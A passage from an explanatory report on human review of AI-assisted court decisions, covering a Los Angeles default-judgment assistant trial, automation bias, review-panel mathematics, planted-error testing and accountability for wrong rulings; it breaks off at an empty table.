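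The most direct evidence from civil courts concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audits past judgments, introduces an AI tool to help court staff check new ones, and tests whether people work better with it.

### Default judgments the court should have refused

The Stanford-led team worked with the court's judges and research attorneys. All the cases were filed by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts from the original lender and sue the borrower. California law requires a debt buyer to support its claim with particular documents. Only 6 percent of defendants in Los Angeles debt cases respond, so in most cases nobody except the court checks the claim for defects.

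The court sends up to 30,000 of these default judgment requests to staff for manual review each year. A file is about 55 pages long, and staff must verify more than a dozen requirements. Based on weekly caseloads and staff hours, the team estimates that research attorneys spend about four minutes on each case.

For the audit, trained law students checked 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They took 14 minutes per case on average. Three students read each file independently, and the team treated the majority's answer as correct. They found that:

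- 4 percent of the cases had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a debt too old to sue on or no proof that the company owned it
- 10 percent had inconsistent amounts, so the court should have ordered the borrower to pay less
- 32 percent had errors that the company should have corrected before judgment, such as missing evidence of the borrower's last known address

In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none on the grounds the team audited, although 6 had major defects. At 30,000 requests a year, a 4 percent rate would mean about 1,200 judgments that the court should have refused. That projection is based on about eight cases, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The audit's answers are also open to some dispute, since two students reading the same file disagreed about one time in eight on whether a company had proved the date of the last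 payment.

### How the assistant finds and cites evidence

The team's tool, the Default Assistant, answers a list of questions about each file and shows the reviewer where each answer comes from. It works in seven steps:

1. Software converts the PDF files, including scanned pages, into text and keeps the tables intact.
2. It splits the text by page and turns each page into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that pages on similar subjects have similar numbers.
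3. For each question, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment, it retrieves the four or ten pages that match best.
4. A large language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
5. Conventional software searches the original file for each quotation. If it finds the passage, it replaces the model's version with the text in the file. If it doesn't, it discards the quotation.
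6. The model receives the surviving quotations and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with a short explanation and citations.
7. The reviewer can open each cited page, with the passage highlighted where possible, before recording an answer.

The fifth step protects strongly against invented quotations, but the model can still draw the wrong conclusion from a real one. It can also miss evidence on a page that the third step failed to retrieve. The team says this happened rarely in the cases it used for development.

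The team chose citations because earlier research found that people can become more likely to accept a model's mistakes when it explains its own reasoning. Pointing them to evidence they can check seems to reduce the problem.

The tool checks for only some of the things that can go wrong in a debt case. None of the seven requirements in the study covers whether the defendant received the summons. A company meets the requirement to show that the defendant agreed to the debt if its complaint includes a contract or a statement recording a purchase, payment or balance transfer. A statement would meet this requirement even if an identity thief had made the purchases. If a defendant never opened the account and never answered the summons, the assistant and its reviewer could both apply the requirements correctly and still approve the judgment against her.

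### The trial with 66 law students

The team randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. All of them first took an 80-minute training session, which the team designed with a court research attorney. Each student then reviewed 12 cases, spending at most ten minutes on each. The team compared 204 reviews from each group.

Students with AI judged about 94 percent of requirements correctly, compared with about 88 percent for students without it, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. They also spent 25.9 percent less time on each requirement. Over the seven requirements, that comes to a little over four minutes per case instead of nearly six, almost as fast as court staff.

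| Requirement | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | AI alone | Time saved | Defects caught without AI | Defects caught with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% | 29 of 32 | 31 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% | 11 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Borrower's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% | 13 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
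| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Borrower's agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% | No defects | No defects |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% | No defects | No defects |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% | 11 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

The accuracy gains are statistically clear for the first three requirements. The time savings are clear for all except ownership and agreement to the debt.

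Most of the gain in accuracy came from fewer false alarms. Students objected to something that was in order roughly 140 times without AI and 75 times with it. They caught 67 of 89 defects without AI and 75 with it. The counts in the table follow from the rates that Worledge and colleagues publish. A false alarm mainly hurts the company by delaying a sound claim, while a missed defect hurts the borrower. Borrowers gained most from the comparison of amounts, where students caught six more excessive requests with AI.

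Borrowers gained less in the cases that the court should have refused outright. The reviews included 11 of these. Students stopped 8 without AI and 9 with it, so they still let two through with AI. A difference of one case is far too small to show that the assistant helped.

### How often students followed wrong advice

Testing the second premise requires comparing the assistant plus a human reviewer with the assistant alone. Comparing students with and without the assistant shows only whether it helps them. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 93 percent of the time and the assisted students about 94 percent. That difference is not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that human review made the assistant's answers more accurate.

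Students who used the AI assistant caught most of its mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without AI had judged correctly. Worledge and colleagues describe this over-reliance in words and a chart but give no overall rate. It appeared across requirements but affected only a few cases for each.

The averages suggest that catching most of the assistant's mistakes added so little because the students also introduced errors of their own. The assistant was wrong on about 7 requirements in 100, and students who used it were wrong on about 6. If the students corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, no more than three or four of their 6 errors can have come from accepting bad advice. The rest, at least two or three, must have come from rejecting good advice.

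The trial differed from real court work in ways that could have helped or hurt the assistant. The participants were students new to debt cases, while court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The students also had up to ten minutes instead of four and an explicit checklist that the court does not use as standard, which probably made the unaided group unusually good. The trial lasted only a few hours, and people who use the tool for months may learn its weak points or stop checking it. The team plans a year-long study with the court.

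### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias can make a reviewer follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the tool didn't flag it. Suppose that in a debt case the tool marks the last payment date as proved and quotes the complaint, which says the borrower paid in December 2022. The company suing must also support that date with a sworn declaration. If the declaration gives an earlier date, the debt may be too old to sue on, but a reviewer who reads only the quoted line will miss the discrepancy.

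*Man and Machine*, a review of studies on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), cites research finding that heavy workloads affect how far people rely on a tool. Better tools may make the problem worse, as Sales warned. The Los Angeles assistant was wrong about once in 14 requirements, so a student would meet a mistake in roughly every second case. If a newer model were wrong once in 200, a reviewer would meet one in about every 29 cases. Checks in the other cases would change nothing, and a busy reviewer might well stop making them.

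Reviewers who do check are still prone to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer they see, even if it carries no information. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge, cites a study of 167 federal magistrate judges. In one experiment, judges read about a severely injured man and decided how much compensation to award him. Some first had to rule on a baseless motion claiming that his case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. They awarded $882,000 on average, while judges who hadn't seen the motion awarded about $1.25 million.

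Anchoring also appears in real courtrooms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2012 study of criminal cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that official guidelines recommended. Judges were free to depart from the recommendation, but their sentences moved towards the mistaken figure. A judge who receives a wrong AI recommendation is in a similar position.

Most of this research concerns numbers, so it is less certain how strongly a full draft ruling would anchor a judge. A draft can influence a judge in more ways than a number can, including through the order of its facts and the choice of which arguments to answer. Dominguez Braswell describes a ruling as the product of many small judgments about framing and assumptions, which badly designed AI can hide. For example, a draft that begins "The defendant used the card for eleven months before disputing the account" assumes that she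 used it herself. A judge might check the eleven months against the card statements and never notice the assumption.

Good writing can also hide a ruling's faults. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), experienced judges assessed rulings that language models had written for the entrance exam of a Polish appeal body. The judges found serious errors of legal logic and warned that such a ruling "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". They were marking an exam, though, and expected to find errors. Newer models probably write better rulings, but that may only make the remaining faults harder to see.

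Judges can avoid much of the anchoring by deciding before they look at the AI's answer, as Birss did with ChatGPT. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows particularly well, after he has made his decision.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, thinks the problem goes beyond any one tool. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which he revised in 2022, he surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that:

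1. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies ask of them.
3. Requiring oversight therefore makes faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.
4. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and the public should be able to review that evidence.

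Human reviewers have difficulty catching errors partly because they have little time. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green, discussing Google's bans on Gmail accounts in 2025, says that human overseers are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Court staff with four minutes per file have the same problem.

The Los Angeles trial partly addresses Green's second step. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes when they had a checklist, ten minutes and a link to the evidence. In an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, however, participants predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone. People may do better when they can look up the answer than when they have to predict what somebody will do.

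Even so, the trial supports Green's fourth step. Its randomised comparison showed that reviewers raised fewer false alarms but stopped only one more fatally defective case. Telling staff to check AI output carefully would not have revealed either result. Courts also cannot rely on public reaction to expose weak review, because Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, found that human review makes algorithmic decisions seem as fair as human ones even when scrutiny is minimal.

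### Judges who received risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less worried about automation bias. Their evidence comes from criminal courts, mainly in the United States, where software scores the risk that a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime. They find that these scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much.

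The best evidence cited here is a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a score that some US judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70 percent of the time, but made about as many errors as judges who didn't see it. An analysis of the same trial found that the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than the judges did. Seeing this less accurate advice doesn't seem to have made the judges' decisions worse.

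Other studies in the review show that judges who reject a recommendation don't always correct an error. In one study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm when they departed from it, apparently because they considered useful details such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether a defendant will misbehave. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that judges departed from the algorithm towards longer sentences for Black defendants. It also found that the algorithm's influence declined over time, which counts against the prediction that judges come to trust such tools more with use.

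These results apply only partly to AI-drafted civil rulings. A risk score is a single number, and the judge still has to write the decision. A tool such as Learned Hand can supply the reasons as well, so accepting its answer saves much more work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left document-generating tools out of their review. They also chose their studies through targeted searches instead of a systematic search, and warn that this may have affected the selection.

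### A trial with judges in Pakistan

The largest experiment with judges and a language model took place in Pakistan's trial courts, which hear civil, family and criminal cases. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups. The first received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, the second received the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and the third received only the general course. JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes and cites the passages it uses. The JudgeGPT training taught judges to check those citations.

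Courts where more judges had received both the chatbot and the specific training resolved more cases. In a district with a typical share of such judges, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 percent. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases did not rise. The researchers also used a language model to compare pairs of judgments from before and after the experiment, and found no decline in quality. Two Pakistani lawyers assessed a sample of the same pairs. Their assessments matched the model's about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they matched each other's.

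Chat records show that judges asked for information, for example about a legal concept, in nearly 60 percent of their requests. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently decided on the answer and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, judges asked the chatbot to do something closer to judging, such as working out the right decision or writing an order with little input from them. If judges adopted those answers, their rulings were AI-driven.

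The trial is good evidence that courts can use such a tool without an obvious fall in quality, but it did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes judges caught. Appeal rates are a weak substitute, because people decide whether to appeal partly on cost, and a litigant may not realise that a judgment left out an important argument. Mehmood and colleagues also can't yet say how often higher courts reverse the judgments, because those appeals take years. The chat records show what judges asked for, but not whether they opened the cited passages before signing.

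### Two federal orders that nobody checked in time

Two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to the business news site PYMNTS. Both withdrew the orders. In letters to Senator Charles Grassley, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for research, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a drafting aid. Both said their courts had issued the orders before their chambers completed the usual review.

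The orders therefore show that a review rule fails if nothing stops a court from issuing an unreviewed draft. They don't show that these judges would have missed the errors if they had looked for them. A court could set its filing system to block an order until the judge has confirmed reading it and somebody has checked the citations. That would have dealt with this failure, although a judge could still confirm without reading.

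Lawyers in the two cases noticed the errors because they had a reason to read the orders closely. The other side can also expose a faulty order later, as happened on appeal in *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia divorce case. A default judgment usually has no such reader, so if the Los Angeles court issued a faulty order against a borrower who had never responded, she might first learn of it when the company took money from her wages.

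Two incidents are very weak evidence of how common the problem is. Courts learn only of the errors that somebody reports, and some of the federal judges in Jaitley and colleagues' survey didn't know whether their clerks used AI.

### Courts also miss errors without AI

Supporters of AI-assisted review can fairly reply that courts make many mistakes without it. Without AI, the Los Angeles court granted all six seriously defective requests in the random sample. By one estimate in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, at least 20 percent of the judges studied made systematic mistakes in predicting which defendants would misbehave on bail.

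Judges can also give weight to things they are legally required to ignore. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy had more influence on the judges. This makes human rulings less predictable, though some people would call it mercy and others an error.

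The reply is a good reason not to demand perfection from a reviewed AI system, but a weaker reason to choose one, because courts have other ways to improve. In the Los Angeles trial, students stopped 8 of the 11 requests that the court should have refused without the AI assistant, and 9 with it. The court had stopped none of the six in its own sample. The comparison is rough because the cases and reviewers differed, but a checklist and a few more minutes may have contributed more than the AI did.

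However, reviewing 30,000 requests for ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours a year, compared with 2,000 hours at four minutes each. Students using the assistant needed little more than four minutes on average, so it might let the court review requests thoroughly with roughly its current staff. That is a better argument for the tool than its small and uncertain effect on fatal defects. The court could also introduce the checklist immediately, with or without AI.

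### When checking is easier than deciding

Checking an AI's answer is easier than deciding the question unaided when the reviewer can compare the answer with something short that the AI didn't write. In Los Angeles, students gained most on the payment date, the written-off balance and the borrower's address. Unaided, they had to search many pages to find any of these, but with a citation they could confirm it on one or two. An earlier experiment with 206 law students, which Worledge and colleagues cite, also supports this. Highlighting passages in a complaint cut reading time by 30 percent with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

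The assistant helped students less when the evidence required more reasoning. To check who owned a debt, students had to trace it through a series of sales from one company to the next. The assistant did not clearly save them time on this task, and they missed half of the few ownership defects with or without it.

Even simple facts can be hard to check when the AI reports that something is missing. A reviewer can check "The last payment was on 4 December 2022" by looking at the cited page, but must search the whole file to check "No declaration supports this date." A court could reduce the risk of missed errors by having staff read the complete file whenever the AI marks a requirement as not satisfied, and fully review a random sample of the files it passes.

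Checking is also fairly easy for judges who decide before they see a draft, as Birss, Rodriguez and the judges who use Frauke do, but they save less time than judges who let AI propose the outcome.

In a contested debt claim, a reviewer can quickly check the arithmetic and the citations. But if the parties dispute who opened the account, checking the machine's finding takes about as long as deciding the question from scratch, because the reviewer has to judge whether the defendant is telling the truth.

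Reviewers can check even less of a custody ruling by looking things up. A draft recommending that the child live with the mother may quote the social worker's report correctly throughout. To review that recommendation properly, the judge still has to decide the case, by weighing the report against the father's evidence and the child's wishes and looking for anything the draft left out.

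## What a panel adds to a single reviewer

A court that appoints three reviewers instead of one expects them to make fewer mistakes together than any of them would alone. The mathematical basis is a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet. It shows that a majority can be much more reliable than its members, but only if they don't all make mistakes on the same cases.

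### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem is about a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote, where one answer is correct. It has two conditions:

1. Competence: each member is right more often than not, and all are equally likely to be right.
2. Independence: whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is.

If panel members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, adding members in pairs makes a correct majority more likely, and its probability approaches certainty as the panel grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. When three independent members are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), the chance that all three are right plus the chance that exactly two are. If each member is right 82 percent of the time, the majority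 is right about 91 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 35 percent of the time, which is worse than a single member.

Adding weaker members can also make decisions less accurate. Suppose a judge who is right 95 percent of the time sits with two novices who are each right 60 percent of the time. If all three votes count equally and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 82 percent of the time, so the court would be right more often if the judge decided alone.

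Reviewers who are right on average may still be usually wrong about a particular group of cases. The encyclopedia gives the example of trials in which witnesses seem honest but are lying. A similar debt case might be one in which an identity thief's purchases look exactly like the borrower's. If most reviewers would approve such a file, a larger panel is even more likely to approve it.

### Thirty thousand debt files

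The worked example below uses rates from the Los Angeles default judgment study. It is only an illustration, because the detection rate comes from just 11 seriously defective cases. If the students had missed one more case, the estimate of 216 missed defects would be about 327, and if they had missed one fewer, it would be about 109.

Suppose a court receives 30,000 requests a year and 4 percent of them, or 1,200, have major defects. A reviewer with AI assistance catches 82 percent of the defects and wrongly rejects 9 percent of the 28,800 valid requests. The table compares the results of different review arrangements.

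| Who decides | Defective requests missed | Valid requests rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 216 | 2,592 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 103 | 658 |
| Majority of three, all errors shared | 216 | 2,592 |
| Any one of three can reject, independent errors | 7 | 7,097 |
| All three must agree to reject, independent errors | 538 | 21 |

A three-member panel that decides by majority misses a defect only if at least two members miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens in about 8.6 percent of defective cases, compared with 18 percent for one reviewer. If all their errors are shared, the panel misses as many defects as one reviewer would, and the court pays for two more reviewers without catching any more defects.

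The voting rule can matter more than the number of members. Letting any member block a judgment protects borrowers very well but delays thousands of sound claims. A court might accept those delays if a rejection only sends the file back for a closer look, since a company can supply a missing document more easily than a borrower can recover wages. Requiring all three members to agree before rejecting a request would protect borrowers less than a single reviewer would.

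Three reviewers who each spend ten minutes on every file need 15,000 hours a year, compared with 2,000 for one reviewer who spends four minutes. Increasing the first reviewer's time from four minutes to ten accounts for 3,000 hours of the difference. The second and third members account for the other 10,000 hours, and together they prevent about 113 missed defects and 1,934 wrongful rejections if errors are independent. The court could save about 4,150 of those hours by calling the third member only when the first two disagree, which would happen in roughly 5,070 files. The results would be the same, because a third vote can't change the outcome once two members agree.

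Real panels probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses are defects that everyone misses, perhaps because the AI's summary left them out, and the other half are independent slips. A majority of three would then miss about 138 defects. A panel of any size would still miss at least 108, because adding members corrects only for the independent slips.

### Why one draft produces the same mistakes

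Reviewers can share errors without speaking to each other. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. If ten jurors have already voted wrongly on the same evidence, an observer who knows the truth can infer that the evidence is misleading and that the eleventh juror will probably be wrong too. Secret voting doesn't prevent this, because the jurors never influenced each other.

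Dietrich and List prove that a larger jury removes mistakes in interpreting the evidence but can't remove faults in the evidence itself. As more competent jurors vote, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the evidence points to the truth, but can't exceed it.

An AI draft adds another step between the facts and the votes. In a debt case, the file describes the debt, the AI writes a draft from the file, and the reviewers read the draft before voting. If they read only the draft, they can hardly be more reliable than it is. If they also read the file, they can correct the draft, but if the company's records are false and nothing in the file reveals it, they will all still repeat the error.

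Automation bias in individual reviewers can become a shared error, even when they rely on the AI draft only part of the time. Some models of group voting include an opinion leader whom the other members sometimes copy, and the draft can play that role. If reviewers copy the draft 40 percent of the time and otherwise judge correctly 82 percent of the time, each is right only about 49 percent of the time when the draft is wrong. A majority will then repeat the draft's error more often than not, and a larger panel makes this more likely.

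Reviewers may not notice how little information the AI's agreement with them adds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that a useful AI signal can make human decisions worse if people treat it as independent of what they already know. A reviewer who reads the company's account statement and then sees that the AI also finds the debt proved may feel twice as sure, even though both conclusions come from the same statement. Consulting chatbots privately can create the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence, because many people can separately consult one authoritative source. Three judges in different buildings who ask the same model about limitation periods could all receive the same wrong answer.

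Even without AI, people tend to make some of the same errors, because some cases are difficult for everyone. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) measured these shared errors in a cancer-diagnosis experiment. In every condition, including the one without AI, groups were less accurate than they would have been if their members' errors were independent. But people who had AI help on the first 15 cases and then worked alone shared far fewer errors than people who never had it, with average scores of about 18 and 32 on the study's measure. AI may therefore reduce independence less when people train with it than when they all consult it on the live case, though diagnosing cancer is very different from reviewing a judgment.

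Shared errors may also affect the majority answers that Worledge and colleagues treated as correct in Los Angeles. Pairs of annotators agreed 92 percent of the time on whether the file proved the written-off balance, but most files are sound, so two people who approve nearly everything will usually agree. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, they scored only 0.50, where 1 is perfect. If all three annotators missed the same defect, the researchers counted the file as sound, so the reported error rates can't include that mistake.

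### Judges who sit together

Members of a panel also influence each other when they discuss a case. The best evidence comes from the US federal courts of appeals, which assign judges to cases more or less at random, usually in panels of three, so researchers can compare how similar judges vote when they sit with different colleagues.

In *Are Judges Political?* (2006), Cass Sunstein, David Schkade and colleagues used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough guide to the judge's views. In many areas of law, judges' votes moved towards the views of the colleagues they sat with. This didn't happen in cases about abortion or capital punishment, where judges seem to have held to their own positions.

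In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (2010), Christina Boyd, Lee Epstein and Andrew Martin examined 13 areas of law and found consistent differences between male and female judges only in sex discrimination cases. Men were about 10 percentage points less likely than women to rule for the person alleging discrimination. They were significantly more likely to do so when a woman sat on the panel with them.

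Neither result shows whether the influence made decisions more accurate, since nobody can check the correct answer to most contested appeals. A colleague may have pointed out something the others overlooked, or they may have agreed with her to avoid a quarrel. But both studies are evidence against treating a panel's three votes as independent opinions.

A heavy workload seems to make judges less likely to voice disagreement. In *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner found that appeal judges dissent less often in courts with heavier caseloads. They argue that judges sometimes keep a disagreement to themselves because writing a dissent takes effort and can strain relations with colleagues. Members of an approval panel with hundreds of AI drafts to clear would have the same reasons to stay silent, so a long run of unanimous approvals would be poor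 evidence that they had checked the drafts separately.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A court can keep reviewers' judgments independent by having them record their answers before they see the AI's or each other's. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied one version of this, in which a person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

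The researchers simulated this procedure using 10 existing datasets with over 41,000 human judgments, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. Separate judgments were more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset.

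The details are less encouraging for a court that wants humans to catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, separate judgments were about 12 percentage points less accurate than those of people who had seen its advice. People who had reached the correct answer kept it 80 percent of the time after seeing wrong advice. In the separate procedure, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47 percent of the time, apparently because the cases the AI got wrong also misled people.

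Separate judgments were more accurate because the AI was right 77 percent of the time and people who saw its advice often ignored it. When correct advice contradicted their first answer, these people accepted it only 34 percent of the time, while an independent tie-breaker agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time. A court that cares most about average accuracy might therefore prefer the tie-break. A court more worried about approving wrong judgments could have reviewers decide first, then see the AI's answer and explain any change, although they would probably reject some good advice.

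*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the same procedure with a majority vote of three people. In six datasets, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the vote and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments. This advantage depends on the AI being at least about as accurate as the people and making different mistakes. When humans and AI make nearly identical decisions, combining them can't be more accurate than using the better of the two.

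Reviewers who work unaided lose the AI's help in finding evidence. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that people who commit to a view before seeing advice can keep their judgment as an additional source of information, but that early advice can give them knowledge they lack. At the speeds measured in the Los Angeles trial, working without AI would add about 750 hours a year for each person reviewing all 30,000 files. As a compromise, software could show reviewers the relevant pages but withhold its recommendation until they have answered.

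A court should also log each reviewer's first answer and when the reviewer saw the AI's answer. As *Recursive Organization Improvement* points out, copying and shared errors can look the same in a record that contains only final answers. A log would help distinguish them and would provide the proof of timing that was missing in the Colombian ChatGPT case.

### Dividing the evidence

Condorcet's independence condition is easier to meet if each juror has a separate piece of evidence. A court could do this by giving one reviewer the original account records, another the sworn declarations and a third the proof that the borrower received the summons. Each would record a finding before they met, so a single misleading document could not influence every finding.

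If panel members divided the file among themselves, no individual reviewer would see a contradiction between documents read by different members, such as two different payment dates. The law also requires the people deciding a case to consider the evidence on both sides, so a court could divide the file for a first reading, but every member would have to examine the rest before voting.

Discussion makes panel members more alike, because they then rely on the same sources, but each of them also knows more. The Stanford encyclopedia describes deliberation this way and notes that a diverse group has more to gain from it. If members made separate findings before discussing the case, they would therefore keep some independence without anyone remaining ignorant of half the case.

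New evidence may help a court more than extra reviewers would. Two more people can't detect a forged application just by reading it, but writing to the original lender might reveal the forgery. A court with money for 10,000 more hours of reading should consider spending some of it on such enquiries, where its procedure allows them.

Giving reviewers different AI tools might also reduce shared errors. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions about income, dating and reoffending with advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Compared with one adviser, three raised accuracy by 3 or 4 percentage points on income and dating but had no clear benefit on reoffending. Five were no better than three. Participants with three advisers also felt less in control of their decisions. Different products can share models and training data, so a court would have to test whether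 they make different mistakes.

### Planting known errors

A panel can't count the errors it misses in ordinary work, because nobody tells it about them. The court could estimate how many it misses by adding altered files to the queue, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. It might take a file with no errors, change the payment date in one declaration, and have the AI draft an approval that overlooks the change.

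With 100 planted defects, an observed detection rate of 82 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 or 8 percentage points, much smaller than with 11 cases. The test would also measure shared errors directly. If each of three reviewers independently misses 18 percent of the defects, all three should miss the same one less than once in 100 files. If all three miss the same dozen, the second and third reviewers add little protection against that kind of error.

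At ten minutes per file, three reviewers need a total of 50 hours to each read 100 extra files. Someone must also prepare the files and make sure that no planted case becomes a real judgment. Reviewers should know that the court runs such tests, but not which files it has altered. A serious limit of the method is that designers can plant only errors they have thought of. A high score on altered dates is weak evidence that reviewers would notice that an account belongs to someone else.

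### Looking at cases the AI did not flag

Some courts may use AI to choose which cases a panel sees. The Los Angeles assistant can flag requests that are more likely to contain errors, and a busy court might be tempted to send only those to reviewers.

Suppose the AI flags 3,000 of the 30,000 requests, including 900 of the 1,200 that are seriously defective. The court approves the 27,000 unflagged requests without review. A perfect panel would stop all 900 defective requests it saw, but the other 300 would still be approved. A larger or more diverse panel, or one with more time, would not change that number. The panel could report that 70 percent of the AI's flags were false alarms, but its files would contain nothing about the defects the AI missed.

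The panel needs to check a random sample of the unflagged requests to find these screening errors. In this example, about 1 in 90 of those requests is defective. A sample of 50 would contain no defects more than half the time, so it could make a faulty screen look safe. A sample of 500 would contain five or six on average and take one reviewer about 83 hours. A sample that size is enough to reveal a problem but not to help most of the people affected, so the court would also need a rule for when to stop using the screen and examine the remaining files.

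Reviewers should receive the sampled and flagged files mixed together, without labels. If they know the AI has passed a file, they may expect it to be sound and read it less carefully.

### Laux's proposal to build distrust into oversight

These remedies all rest on the assumption that reviewers will sometimes fail. Johann Laux, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, bases a general design on that assumption in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). He takes an idea from democratic theory, that institutions earn trust by guarding against incompetent or badly motivated officials. He distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can affect a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who correct it later. An approval panel belongs to the first group, and appeal and audit panels belong to the second.

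He proposes six principles, which a court could apply as follows:

- Justification: show with evidence that the reviewers are competent.
- Periodical mandates: rotate outside auditors so that they don't become dependent on the companies they check.
- Collective decisions: have several people decide instead of one.
- Limited powers: let oversight bodies check each other so that none controls everything.
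- Accountability: give people a way to challenge failed oversight.
- Transparency: publish how the oversight works and how well reviewers perform in tests.

Laux is more confident that groups guard against bad motives than that they improve competence. Three reviewers are harder to corrupt than one, but he considers the effect on competence highly uncertain because groups can polarise or amplify their members' errors. He also thinks two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by combining their judgments, and suggests that the EU's two-person check for biometric identification would need a third member if accuracy is its aim. The worked example supports him on majority voting, since two reviewers who disagree produce no majority.

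Some of the principles conflict. Rotation may keep auditors impartial, but it can remove them just as they become good at finding errors. A court could rotate one member at a time so that experienced auditors always outnumber the newcomer, but the newcomer might then defer to them.

Laux argues for his design principles but did not test them on panels, in courts or elsewhere. His requirement of justification also applies to the proposal. A court that adopted the proposal could start by publishing how many planted errors each reviewer missed and how many the whole panel missed together.

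## Who answers for a wrong ruling

Suppose the borrower with the $4,000 debt replies to the summons on time, saying she never opened the account. The court's software leaves her denial out of its summary and proposes a ruling for the card company. A judge and two other panel members approve the proposal without opening her reply, and the judge signs the ruling. The company starts taking $125 a week from her wages. The argument for panels assumes that somebody will have to answer for this mistake.

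### Accountability, liability and transparency

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gives a fuller definition in which that person can also ask questions and pass judgement.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or accept a penalty. A software company can meet a liability by paying a borrower a settlement, without admitting or explaining anything. Transparency means people can find out what happened. A court that publishes its tool's error rate is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody can question the rate or order a change.

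When Senator Grassley asked Judges Neals and Wingate about their faulty AI-assisted orders, both wrote letters explaining what had gone wrong. The letters provided more transparency than accountability, because a senator can't discipline a judge. In the borrower's case, a higher court could reverse the judge who signed the ruling, and a disciplinary body could punish misconduct, but American law doesn't let her sue the judge for damages.

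### Five candidates

| Who | What they knew | What they controlled | Likely sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
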